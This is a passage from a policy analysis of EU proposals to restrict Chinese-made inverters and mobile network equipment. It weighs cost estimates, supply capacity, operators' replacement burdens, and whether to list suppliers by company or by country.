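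Elsewhere the cost looks modest. A Commission official expected European inverters to cost about 2% more, while S&P Global's analyst put the increase at 10–20%. The two estimates would agree if the official meant the cost of a whole project, since a 20% increase in inverter prices adds 2% when inverters make up a tenth of the total. Supply looks adequate but tight. S&P Global puts European demand at around 60 GW a year and the European factory capacity available to meet it at a little over 50 GW, so buyers would need to import some inverters from countries other than China.

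Replacing mobile equipment that already works is harder to justify on cost. *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that the heads of 17 European operators warned that removal could use up the money for new 5G and 6G networks and interrupt service. The operators would bear much of the expense, so they have an interest in describing it as large. Britain gave its operators about seven years to remove equipment from 5G networks. The Parliament's two-year deadline would force European operators to scrap equipment they would otherwise replace in the normal course of business.

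A proportionate policy would vary with the equipment. Ruter's buses have one connection and an owner with engineers who can run a gateway, so a ban is unnecessary for now. The same is true of large solar plants if their owners can confirm there is no hidden radio. The case for excluding a supplier is stronger for household inverters, because nobody is there to run a gateway and millions of them together can affect the whole grid. The EU's funding rule applies mostly to large plants, which are the easiest to protect by other means.

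Listing risky companies instead of countries answers the complaint about discrimination only formally. Huawei and Sungrow are subject to the same Chinese law. If that law is the main reason to distrust them, the list will cover much the same suppliers as a ban on Chinese companies would. If the EU instead demands evidence about each company's conduct, it may list very few. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, thinks that refusing to name China weakens the EU's position.
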